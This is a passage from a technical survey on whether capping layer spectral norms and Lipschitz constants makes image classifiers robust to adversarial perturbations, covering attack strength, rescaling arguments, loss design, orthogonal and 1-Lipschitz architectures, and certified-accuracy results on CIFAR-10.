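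Farnia and colleagues also prove bounds on the error under each attack. As in the bound of Bietti and colleagues, one term counts training examples with narrow margins, here measured after the attack, and another shrinks as the training set grows. For the fast gradient method, the second term contains the factor

P · (1 + (ε/κ) · P · S).

Here P is the product of the spectral norms, S is the sum ‖W₁‖ + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ + … + P, and κ is a lower bound on the length of the loss gradient. The ε term arises because changing the weights also changes the attack, and the direction of the attack becomes unstable when the gradient is very short.

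This part is sensitive to the norms. In a network with eight layers, P · S is 0.56 if every norm is 0.8, 8 if every norm is 1, and about 85 if every norm is 1.2. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of small norms because it holds κ fixed. Under the assumptions of the proof, the loss gradient cannot be longer than P, so κ has to fall along with P. The part with ε is therefore at least εS, which still grows with the norms, from 3.3ε to 8ε to 19.8ε in the three cases.

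The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Farnia and colleagues found similar results with ReLU in practice. In their experiments, as in those of Bietti's group, limiting the norms helped a network already training on adversarial examples.

### How strong were the attacks?

A stronger attack can only lower a network's measured robust accuracy, so it could overturn a reported success but not a reported failure. The conclusions that clipping alone and the global penalty failed are therefore fairly safe for the networks tested, but the reported gains may be overstated if the attacks were weak.

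Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval training on wide residual networks with the fast gradient sign method and found that it improved robustness. This attack takes only one step, so it can easily miss a perturbation that a longer search would find. Tsuzuku and colleagues later used the C&W attack and found that Parseval training did slightly worse than weight decay. Their finding is a reason not to rely on the original result, though it does not refute it because the networks differ. Gouk and colleagues rescaled VGG's weights and improved its accuracy on unaltered images, which does not measure resistance to attack.

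#### Projected SGD on polynomial networks

Zhu and colleagues reported much larger gains from a constraint alone. Their polynomial networks have no activation functions, and their cap on the ℓ∞ operator norm suits ℓ∞ attacks better than a spectral-norm cap would. They trained for 50 epochs without the cap, then for another 50 with a projection every ten steps to enforce it.

The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST for polynomials of degree 4 and degree 10. The PGD attacks took 20 steps.

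| Attack and ℓ∞ size | Degree 4, no cap | Degree 4, capped | Degree 10, no cap | Degree 10, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| One-step attack, 0.1 | 12.9% | 46.4% | 16.0% | 44.7% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 5.6% | 49.6% | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 0.3 | 0.2% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 30.5% |

Weight decay gave almost no protection, and a penalty on the Jacobian gave much less than the spectral-norm cap. For instance, the degree-4 network trained with the Jacobian penalty kept 12.2% accuracy under PGD attacks of size 0.1.

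But the table also shows that, at size 0.1, both capped networks did better against 20 steps of PGD than against a one-step attack. PGD can also reach the image that the one-step attack produces, so a PGD attack that worked well should do at least as much damage. On these networks it evidently missed many adversarial examples that the simpler attack found, so the true robust accuracy is lower than the PGD figures. The one-step results still show a large gain, and Zhu and colleagues report the same pattern under other attacks, including a targeted version of APGD.

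The caps that worked best under attack were tighter than those that worked best on clean images, so the clean accuracies in the first row may come from different networks than the results in the rows below. If so, the table does not show the clean accuracy lost by using the tighter caps.

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10. With a convolutional polynomial network, the cap raised accuracy from 6.0% to 15.1% under the one-step attack, and from 0.4% to 11.7% under PGD at size 0.3. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, so gains of this kind can occur without practical protection.

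Zhu and colleagues also combined the cap with adversarial training on one-step examples. On E-MNIST, a set of handwritten characters, adding the cap raised robust accuracy under PGD only from 68.4% to 68.5% at size 0.1, but from 35.6% to 42.2% at size 0.3. Bietti and colleagues similarly found that a tighter cap could help against strong attacks.

#### What AutoAttack changed

Before 2020, researchers usually chose the attacks, step size and number of steps used to test their own defences. A poor choice could make a defence look more robust than it was. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein then released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings for every defence. Two are versions of APGD, one of which uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image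 counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

Each of the four attacks covers a different way the test could fail. If a network's logits are very large, the gradient of the classification loss can round to zero, which stops ordinary PGD. Networks with small spectral norms are less likely to have this problem, since their logits tend to be small. But their gradients may still point in directions that don't help the attack, and Square can succeed in those cases.

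The experiments by Bietti, Roth, Farnia and their respective colleagues all predate AutoAttack. The 40-step attack used by Bietti and colleagues is a reasonable test for a network without batch normalization or other unusual parts. A 10-step attack is a lighter test, although Roth and colleagues checked that their conclusions held with more steps. It is therefore plausible that adding clipping to adversarial training improves robustness, but the size of the gain under AutoAttack is unknown. More recent networks with strict bounds, such as those of Chiron and colleagues, keep substantial accuracy under AutoAttack.

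### Clipping inside sharpness-aware minimization

Spectral-SAM, a 2025 method, combines clipping with *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. SAM's *ascent step* moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss and computes the gradient there. Its *descent step* then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient.

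Adversarial training perturbs images during training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs weights instead, but it also provides some robustness to changes in images. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024), SAM alone raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4%. This test was much easier than the usual one because the perturbations had an ℓ2 size of 32/255, about a quarter of RobustBench's limit of 0.5.

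*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Meets Spectral Norm* tests Spectral-SAM, which clips the singular values of each layer after both the ascent step and the descent step. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with Spectral-SAM were more robust to PGD and AutoAttack than those trained with SAM or with Eigen-SAM, a variant that targets the sharpest direction of the loss. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. The experiments used ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18, which normally include batch normalization, so capping the weights may not have capped how much the layers amplified their inputs. The comparison with other forms of SAM also does not show how close the method comes to adversarial training.

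Clipping only after the ascent step made the singular values grow and reduced robustness. A network with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3, and the cap is 1. Once w is well above the cap, clipping after the ascent step always gives a weight of 1, where the gradient is 1 − 3 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the descent step then adds 0.2 to the original, unclipped weight. Because the gradient always comes from the clipped weight, this repeats at every step, even after w has passed 3, and w grows without limit. Clipping again after the descent step returns w itself to 1 and stops the growth.

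## Whether small norms are needed or enough

Capping the spectral norm of every layer is meant to defend a network by giving it a small Lipschitz constant, so that a small change to an image changes the logits only slightly and the predicted class stays the same.

The first step holds if the caps apply to whole layers and no other operation, such as batch normalization, amplifies the signal. The second step is the definition of the Lipschitz constant. The third holds only if the margins are wide. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, for which the distance from an image to the decision boundary has an exact formula. This makes the classifier easy to certify, but it is not robust if its margins are small.

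Even with wide margins added, the argument shows only that small norms can be enough. A network might also be robust with large ones.

### Rescaling every layer

A ReLU network without skip connections gives every image, clean or perturbed, the same label after every weight matrix is multiplied by a positive number c and the biases of each layer l by cˡ. Since max(0, ca) = c · max(0, a), this change scales the output of layer l by cˡ and the logits of a k-layer network by cᵏ, so the highest logit stays the highest.

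Suppose each of 11 layers has a spectral norm of 2 and the designer wants a cap of 0.8. Setting c = 0.4 achieves this, with the following effect on an image whose margin was 10:

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of each layer | 2 | 0.8 |
| Product bound | 2,048 | 0.086 |
| Margin | 10 | 0.00042 |
| Certified radius | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

The product bound is about 24,000 times smaller, but the two networks are equally robust. If the layers have different norms, c can be chosen to bring the largest norm down to the cap. So for any cap τ above zero, every classifier of this kind has a copy that satisfies the cap and has exactly the same adversarial examples.

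Uniform rescaling fails in a residual network, because the skip connections carry their input forward unscaled. But dividing the final logits by a constant works for any architecture. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses this to show that any network with Lipschitz constant L has a counterpart with constant 1 that classifies every input the same way.

Robustness depends on the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant. A cap on spectral norms does not rule out any decision rule that a plain ReLU network can represent, so it can affect robustness only by changing which rule training finds, either through the loss or through the path the weights take.

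The cross-entropy loss does depend on scale. With two classes and a margin of M, it is ln(1 + e^(−M)). The original network's loss on its image is 0.00005. The rescaled network gives the same answer, but its loss is 0.6929, barely below the 0.6931 of a 50–50 guess. Under a cap, training can therefore lower the loss only by widening the margins relative to the cap, which may move the decision boundary away from the images.

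Without a cap on weight norms, training can lower the loss just by scaling up the logits. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the cross-entropy loss approaches zero on a training set with at least two labels, the network's Lipschitz constant and the norm of at least one weight matrix grow without limit. When they trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

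### Large norms in robust networks

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, dispute the claim that large norms make a network vulnerable. The claim holds only if large layer norms produce a large global Lipschitz constant and a large global constant produces steep slopes near the images, but neither is guaranteed. In a network like the earlier one whose second layer erases whatever the first keeps, the global constant is zero however large the norms are.

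For the second step, Liang and Huang assume that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. They prove that some network then classifies every image correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. To make the network's Lipschitz constant large, they add two regions of inputs outside the range of pixel values and require its outputs on one region to differ from those on the other by at least 1. As the gap between the regions shrinks, the constant grows without limit, but the network stays just as robust on images.

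Liang and Huang prove that robustness does not require a small global Lipschitz constant. For an ordinary classifier, rescaling is a quicker proof, since multiplying a robust network's logits by a million also multiplies its constant by a million without changing its predictions. Liang and Huang's result is stronger because their network outputs a number close to the label itself, which fixes the scale. However, the steep region in their proof lies where no valid image can be. A small constant could still be a useful way to achieve robustness.

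#### The clipping experiments

They also trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several ways of reducing norms, including the method of Sedghi and colleagues for clipping the full convolution. Under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255, all the networks had essentially zero robust accuracy. Liang and Huang therefore compared them at 1/255:

| Network | No clipping | Cap 2.0 | Cap 1.5 | Cap 1.0 | Cap 0.5 | Cap 0.1 |
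|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 41.7% | 35.2% | 44.1% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 37.4% | 35.2% | 35.6% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 28.8% | 29.0% | 28.8% | 27.7% | 28.5% |

Liang and Huang conclude that reducing norms can slightly hurt robustness, but the results for clipping are mixed. VGG-11 and RegNetX lost robustness at every cap, while ResNet-18 gained robustness at four of the five caps and was most robust at the tightest. Clipping usually improved clean accuracy on the three networks other than VGG-11.

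The attacks used ℓ∞ perturbations, whereas clipping limits stretching in ℓ2. This mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, because Liang and Huang also tried *norm decay*, a penalty that can target each layer's ℓ∞ operator norm. At a fairly strong setting, norm decay lowered ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 37.0% to 20.0%.

Batch normalization is a more serious problem for interpreting the results. In some runs, the batch-normalization layers' amplification grew sharply, apparently compensating for the reduced weights. Liang and Huang then combined norm decay with a cap of 5 on those layers' amplification, and robust accuracy stayed low. But eight layers that each amplify a change fivefold can together amplify it about 390,000 times, so these networks may never have had a small Lipschitz constant. The experiments are good evidence that shrinking the weights of a standard network does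 not make it robust, but weaker evidence about networks in which every operation has a tight bound.

#### Norms after adversarial training

Liang and Huang also measured the layers' ℓ∞ operator norms after standard adversarial training with PGD and after two variants, ALP and TRADES, which add a penalty when the network's outputs for a clean image and its perturbed copy differ. The adversarially trained networks were far more robust than ordinary ones, but their norms were similar or larger. Similarly, Bietti and colleagues found that the product of spectral norms rose as they strengthened adversarial training.

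So robust networks do not need small layer norms, at least when robustness is measured by attacks. However, the norms alone are not a fair way to compare networks, because of the rescaling argument. A network with norms twice as large may also have much wider margins, and its batch-normalization layers may amplify less. Liang and Huang did not measure the margins, so their results do not show whether adversarial training raises or lowers sensitivity relative to the margins.

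They suggest that constraining the norms may make a network less able to become flat around the images, because it needs its limited slope to keep clean accuracy high. This is plausible, but they did not test it by measuring the slopes around the images.

### Limits of layer-by-layer bounds

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, are more optimistic about small constants and attribute the problem to how researchers bound them. They prove that if examples of different classes are more than c apart, some function with a global Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies all of them correctly under every perturbation shorter than c/2.

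The proof puts a cone around each example, with height +1 for one class and −1 for the other, falling to zero at a distance of c/2. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 in ℓ2 from the nearest image of another class. A function with a Lipschitz constant of about 0.44 could therefore protect those images against perturbations of up to 2.29, more than four times RobustBench's limit. But this function only memorizes its examples and outputs zero outside the cones. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably do badly on new images.

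Networks trained with the product bound fell far short of this. Huster and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 500 hidden units on handwritten digits and penalized the product of its two layers' norms. Strengthening the penalty increased the distance within which they could certify images, but accuracy on unaltered digits fell and the certified distance eventually stopped growing. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were underfitting. Adding layers helped only a little.

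One cause is that the product bound overestimates the steepness of functions that bend. A ReLU network computes the absolute value |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The slope of |x| is never steeper than 1, but the product bound is 2, and Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network computing |x| has a smaller product bound when the bound uses ℓ∞ norms. Functions with more bends need even larger bounds. Huster and colleagues say that the limit extends to the spectral norm, but the inequality they rely on is false for some matrices, such as a single column of two 1s, so their proof covers only ℓ∞.

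Huster and colleagues also tested a tighter method that bounds two neighbouring layers together by considering which hidden units can be on. This method gives the correct Lipschitz constant of 1 for |x|, and it certified the digits at larger distances than the product bound did. They therefore recommend better bounds and more expressive networks rather than abandoning Lipschitz constants.

### Guarantees for untested inputs

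Most of the evidence against small norms comes from attacks, which test a network only on the perturbations they try. A certificate from a global bound covers every perturbation within its radius. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and the ability to prove it are separate properties. An adversarially trained network may be very hard to fool but offer no way to prove this for a given image.

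Spectral-norm constraints are still useful as a defence for users who need a proof of robustness, even if adversarially trained networks do better under attack. But they provide a useful proof only when the designer knows a bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant and the margins are wide enough to give useful certified radii. Clipping the singular values of reshaped filter matrices, as Bietti and colleagues did, gives only a loose bound.

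Only the ratio of the bound to the margin matters, so the bound itself doesn't have to be small. In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) adjust the loss to the margin and the Lipschitz constant, and train certifiable networks with large Lipschitz constants.

A certificate also depends on the software that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers checked a published certification program and found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

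### Changing the loss

In reply to Huster's group, Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constraint limits what a network can represent in regression, where the output has to match particular values, but not in classification, where only the decision boundary matters. They trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. Their networks use special layers that avoid the problem with |x|, so this does not show that a ReLU network with capped weight norms could do the same.

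They argue that the loss partly causes the poor accuracy of such networks. Cross-entropy can include a factor s, the inverse of the temperature T in LiST, which multiplies the logits before the loss is computed. Most software sets s to 1. This hardly matters in an unconstrained network, because training can adjust the scale of the logits. Under a constraint, s determines how the network uses its limited slope.

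A small example shows how. Suppose that 90 training images of class A lie at position 0 on a line, and 10 images of class B lie at position 1. The network has a single output f, negative for A and positive for B, and its slope cannot exceed 1. The value of f at position 1 can therefore be at most 1 higher than at position 0. Minimizing the average cross-entropy gives these results:

| Factor s | f at A | f at B | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attacks of size 0.3 | Accuracy under attacks of size 1 |
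|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.34 | −1.34 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | −0.61 | 0.39 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | −0.51 | 0.49 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With s = 1, the network labels every image A, so its 90 correct answers are very stable and its 10 wrong answers are also stable. With s = 10, it classifies both groups correctly and withstands small attacks, but a large attack can move any image across the boundary. The network switches between these behaviours at s ≈ 2.8. Every network in the table has the same Lipschitz constant, so the loss alone determines the trade-off.

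Raising the slope limit from 1 to 10 while keeping s = 1 would give the same decisions as the second row. Changing a cap therefore also has the effect of changing a loss setting, and in a deep network even a small change matters a lot. By the rescaling argument, raising every norm in an 11-layer ReLU network from 0.8 to 1.0 multiplies the logits by about 11.6, as would raising s by that factor. Bietti and colleagues varied τ with the loss fixed, which changed both the constraint and the effective temperature. Some of their caps may have failed because the loss did not suit them.

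In tests on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks, Béthune and colleagues could trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy by changing the parameters of the loss. With suitable settings, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy. They also show that, among classifiers with the highest possible accuracy, the one with the largest certificates outputs each input's exact distance to the decision boundary. At the other extreme, as the loss parameter s approaches zero, training maximizes the average certified margin, counting wrong answers as negative. The resulting classifier can be almost as bad as guessing, even if the classes do not overlap.

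Under this reply, the designer keeps the constraint but has to choose the loss, the cap on singular values and the size of the attack together, because clipping singular values without changing the usual loss is not enough.

### Local bounds

Robustness on real images depends only on the slopes near them, and a function can be flat there but steep elsewhere, as in the earlier example of two points on a line. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an extreme case, a classifier whose output jumps halfway between two training examples. It has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet an attacker must move either example half the distance to the other to change its label. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), which trains networks for wide margins, lists its use of global Lipschitz constants as a limitation because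 they can be too conservative.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues make the best-known case for local control in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. They also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. This classifier scores each class by its distance from the input, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score.

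Yang and colleagues present this as a result about local slopes, but their function also satisfies a global bound. When an input moves, its distance to any class changes by at most the length of the move, so no score is steeper than 1/r anywhere. Like the proof of Huster and colleagues, this shows that a global constraint is compatible with well-separated classes.

Proving that such a classifier exists, whether its bound is local or global, also leaves open whether training can find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A simple learning algorithm reaches 100% accuracy on unaltered data for every task, but no algorithm averages even 51% robust accuracy across the family.

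Yang and colleagues' measurements are better evidence for local control. For each test image, they searched for the perturbation that gave the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged the resulting ratios across images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under a 10-step PGD attack of ℓ∞ size 0.031.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average local ratio |
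|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Penalty on local nonlinearity | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

The more robust networks generally had flatter outputs near the images. But adversarial training gave twice the robustness of the gradient penalty at almost the same ratio. Margins may explain the difference, since robustness can't be judged from a local slope alone, any more than from a global constant alone.

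Controlling local slopes means replacing the spectral-norm constraint with another defence, such as adversarial training or a penalty on the slopes around each image. These defences are also prone to the overfitting described earlier. The adversarially trained network in the table had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images, 50 points higher than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% but did not help standard adversarial training. A spectral-norm cap could complement local methods because it also limits the slope around test images, which may be why Farnia and colleagues found that spectral normalization improved adversarial training.

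## Networks with a strict bound on every layer

To get useful certificates, designers usually make every layer *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The product bound is then 1 at any depth, and an image with margin M has a certified radius of M/√2. Fixing the bound at 1 loses no generality, since rescaling the logits does not change the predictions.

To certify useful radii, the method of Bietti and colleagues would need a cap on the full convolution, a bound on every other operation and a loss that rewards wide margins. The layers' slopes would also have to be close to the maximum the cap allows, because if the network is much flatter than its bound, the certified radii will be far smaller than the true distances to the decision boundary.

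### Why a ceiling is not enough

A layer with a spectral norm of at most 1 can shorten but not lengthen the gradient that passes back through it. If each of ten layers shortens the gradient by 30%, less than 3% of its length remains (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The certificate still assumes a slope of 1, so the certified radius is about 35 times smaller than it could be. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) identified this problem and proposed layers that preserve the gradient's length.

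A square weight matrix whose singular values are all 1 is called *orthogonal*. It only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves all lengths. Clipping at 1 turns singular values of 3, 0.5 and 0.1 into 1, 0.5 and 0.1, whereas orthogonalization sets all three to 1.

Miyato and colleagues had objected that equal singular values destroy information about which directions matter. Anil and colleagues partly answered this by proving that if a network with weight norms of at most 1 has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, each of its weight matrices can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function. The classifier with the largest certificates, which outputs the exact distance to the decision boundary, has this slope. The theorem does not cover flatter functions, which may need smaller singular values.

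Anil and colleagues orthogonalize a matrix during training with two or three rounds of the cubic Newton–Schulz iteration. They run 15 or more rounds at the end of training to make the bound tight. The gradient passes through the iteration, so the weight updates account for its effect.

### Orthogonal convolutions

Anil and colleagues worked with fully connected layers. Li and colleagues extended the idea to convolutions by building each filter from steps that cannot change the length of the input. In one dimension, a step splits the vector of channel values at each position into two perpendicular parts, leaves one in place and moves the other to the neighbouring position. Nothing is lost or duplicated, so the total length stays the same. Several steps in a row, along with a rotation of the channels, give a wider filter. For images, the steps alternate between vertical and horizontal moves.

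The possible filters form separate families, which makes training harder. Each step moves a whole number of channel directions, so small weight changes cannot turn a filter that moves 10 directions into one that moves 11. One-dimensional filters of width 3 with 64 channels form 258 disconnected families. Li and colleagues always move half the directions and show that, with twice as many channels, this single family can reproduce all the others that their construction can reach. They call the method BCOP, for block convolution orthogonal parameterization.

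BCOP also restricts the rest of the network. It uses circular padding because a zero-padded convolution can be orthogonal only if its filters cover a single pixel. Li and colleagues left out batch normalization and skip connections, and they rearranged pixels into extra channels instead of using strides and pooling.

"Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks" compared BCOP with three other ways of holding the norm of every full convolution at 1. On CIFAR-10, the larger BCOP network reached 72.2% clean accuracy and 58.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Rescaling each convolution by its norm gave 67.5% and 53.6%. In the layer examined, rescaling and the method that orthogonalizes the reshaped filter matrix and then shrinks it had both pushed many singular values towards zero. With singular value clipping, most values started near 0.5 and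 training raised some of them towards 1. BCOP outperformed all three methods, which supports the view that an upper bound on the norm alone leaves much of the permitted slope unused.

### The absolute value problem

Orthogonal weights do not help if the activation function shortens the gradient, as the ReLU does whenever it switches off a unit that affects the output. As a result, a ReLU network whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1 cannot represent the function |x|, which has a slope of 1 on one side of zero and −1 on the other.

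Take a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer of ReLUs. Let u be the vector of weights into the hidden units and v the vector of weights out of them, with both lengths at most 1. Far to the right, only the units with positive uᵢ are on, and the slope p is the sum of their products uᵢvᵢ. Far to the left, only the units with negative uᵢ are on, and their products add up to the slope q. Therefore

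|p| + |q| ≤ |u₁v₁| + |u₂v₂| + … ≤ ‖u‖ · ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The function |x| has p = 1 and q = −1, so |p| + |q| = 2 and no such network can compute it. The steepest symmetric V such a network can produce is |x|/2.

A ReLU network with every norm at most 1 cannot represent |x| exactly, however many layers it has. To match the slope of |x|, which is 1 or -1, every layer must preserve the length of the gradient, so no unit that affects the output can ever switch off. But a ReLU network in which no such unit switches off is linear. Anil and colleagues prove that the same limitation holds for any activation function that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz, including tanh and a suitably scaled sigmoid. In their experiments, ReLU networks with tight norm bounds kept most units switched on and so lost much of their ability to represent curved functions.

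Their alternative, *GroupSort*, divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only moves numbers around, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, the function is called *MaxMin*, and it gives |x| exactly:

x → (x/√2, −x/√2) → (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2) → |x|.

The first arrow multiplies by a matrix of norm 1, and the second puts the larger value first. The third subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which is also multiplication by a matrix of norm 1. Anil and colleagues also prove that GroupSort networks with capped weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues point out that this result applies to ℓ∞ and does not transfer directly to ℓ2.

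Changing the architecture also works. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers of the form

x − tWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ t ≤ 2/‖W‖².

Ordinary residual blocks have a bound above 1, but these layers are always 1-Lipschitz. This is because the same matrix W appears on both sides of the ReLU and the minus sign makes the two terms partly cancel. For example, with W = 1, b = 0 and t = 2, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Murari and colleagues prove that networks of such layers can approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm.

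### Goujon's theorem

In *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (November 2026), Goujon proved that plain ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz map, with any number of inputs and outputs, to within any positive error everywhere on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The earlier results had seemed to suggest that such networks were missing many useful functions. The proof checker Lean 4 has verified the theorem. Classifiers need the case of several outputs, which Brau and colleagues had described as unknown a month earlier.

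The proof first reduces the problem to a finite set of sample points. Neither f nor the network can change by more than its input does. So if every point in K is within ε/3 of a sample, and the network is within ε/3 of f at each sample, then the network is within ε of f on all of K.

The network then has to carry each sample x to its target y = f(x). Goujon places the two in separate coordinates and turns (x, 0) gradually into (0, y) in J small steps, each a rotation by 90°/J. The available building blocks can turn the differences between samples by an angle θ only if they also shrink them by a factor of cos θ. The total shrinkage is therefore

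cos(90°/J)ᴶ,

which is 0.5 for two steps, 0.88 for ten and 0.988 for a hundred. A single step would have to turn everything by 90° and would shrink it to nothing.

A long chain of projections onto half-spaces can approximate each step. Each projection leaves points inside its half-space unchanged and moves the others to the nearest point on the boundary. A ReLU network can do this with matrices of norm at most 1. It rotates the space so that the boundary is perpendicular to one coordinate axis, limits that coordinate to at most β, and rotates back. A ReLU can apply this limit because min(t, β) = β − ReLU(β − t). The other coordinates must pass through unchanged, so the network adds a large constant to keep them positive at the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. Because every piece is 1-Lipschitz, later layers cannot amplify the errors of earlier ones.

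The theorem is consistent with the result about |x|, because a capped ReLU network can approximate |x| as closely as desired on a bounded interval but can never equal it. The proof sets no limit on width or depth, so the networks it constructs may be enormous, and it does not establish whether training can find them. Goujon also notes that the ℓ2 norm is essential, since under caps on the ℓ∞ operator norm ReLU networks cannot even approximate some 1-Lipschitz functions.

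In practice, the choice of activation still matters. Li and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to make their average output on real photographs exceed their average output on generated ones by as much as possible. Networks do better on this task when they use the full slope the bound allows. With BCOP layers, the difference was 9.91 for MaxMin and 8.28 for ReLU. With rescaled convolutions, it was 7.39 for MaxMin and 7.06 for ReLU. Goujon's theorem implies that ReLU networks can in principle reach any 1-Lipschitz function, so they probably did worse because they need more depth or are harder to train.

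### Training for wide margins

A 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss may produce certified radii that are correct but close to zero. A simple remedy is the *hinge loss*, which penalizes the network for each image whose margin is below a chosen target. Li and colleagues used a target of 0.7071 on CIFAR-10, which is √2 × 0.5, so the loss for an image is zero once its certified radius reaches 0.5.

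Brau and colleagues describe several refinements. *GloRo* adds an extra class to the network's output, with a score equal to the runner-up's plus √2 · L · ε. If the extra class wins, the image has no certificate at radius ε, so ordinary cross-entropy training also trains for certification. *EMMA* adjusts the required gap for each image to concentrate training on the rival classes that are close to winning. Another loss, used with the BRONet architecture, reduces the reward for widening margins that already comfortably exceed the target. All three direct the limited slope to the images where it can change the certified accuracy.

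### From BCOP to LipNeXt

Most constructions after BCOP train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one. A *skew-symmetric* matrix, whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal, is a convenient starting point because its exponential is always orthogonal. For example, the exponential of the matrix with rows (0, −t) and (t, 0) is a rotation by the angle t. SOC computes the exponential for convolutions with a truncated series, while Cayley layers apply a different formula to the small matrix at each frequency. AOL rescales the weights so that the norm is at most 1. It doesn't force the singular values to be equal, but they end up nearly equal after training. SLL uses residual layers like those of Murari and colleagues, and BRONet builds its layers from reflections.

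These conversions take time in every forward pass. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) instead stores orthogonal matrices and updates them so that they remain orthogonal. Each step multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A, which amounts to a small rotation. Because the steps are small, the first three terms of the exponential's series, I + A + ½A², are usually enough.

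The truncation causes a slight drift. When the Frobenius norm of A is 0.05, the largest value at which LipNeXt uses only these terms, a two-dimensional rotation lengthens vectors by about 2 parts in 10 million per step. Over 10,000 steps this would add up to 0.2%. LipNeXt therefore computes a singular value decomposition at the end of every epoch and resets all the singular values to 1, whereas projected SGD needs a decomposition after every step.

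LipNeXt has no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that, with circular padding and a filter that is small compared with the image, a filter acting on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image. Each LipNeXt block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel up, down, left or right, and rotates back. Together these steps are equivalent to an orthogonal convolution with a plus-shaped filter, and they resemble the steps in BCOP. The block then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some channels, which preserves the gradient's length as MaxMin does.

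#### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii. The last two rows are for networks that also trained on images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP (2019) | – | 72.2% | 58.3% | – | – |
| SOC (2021) | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
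| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
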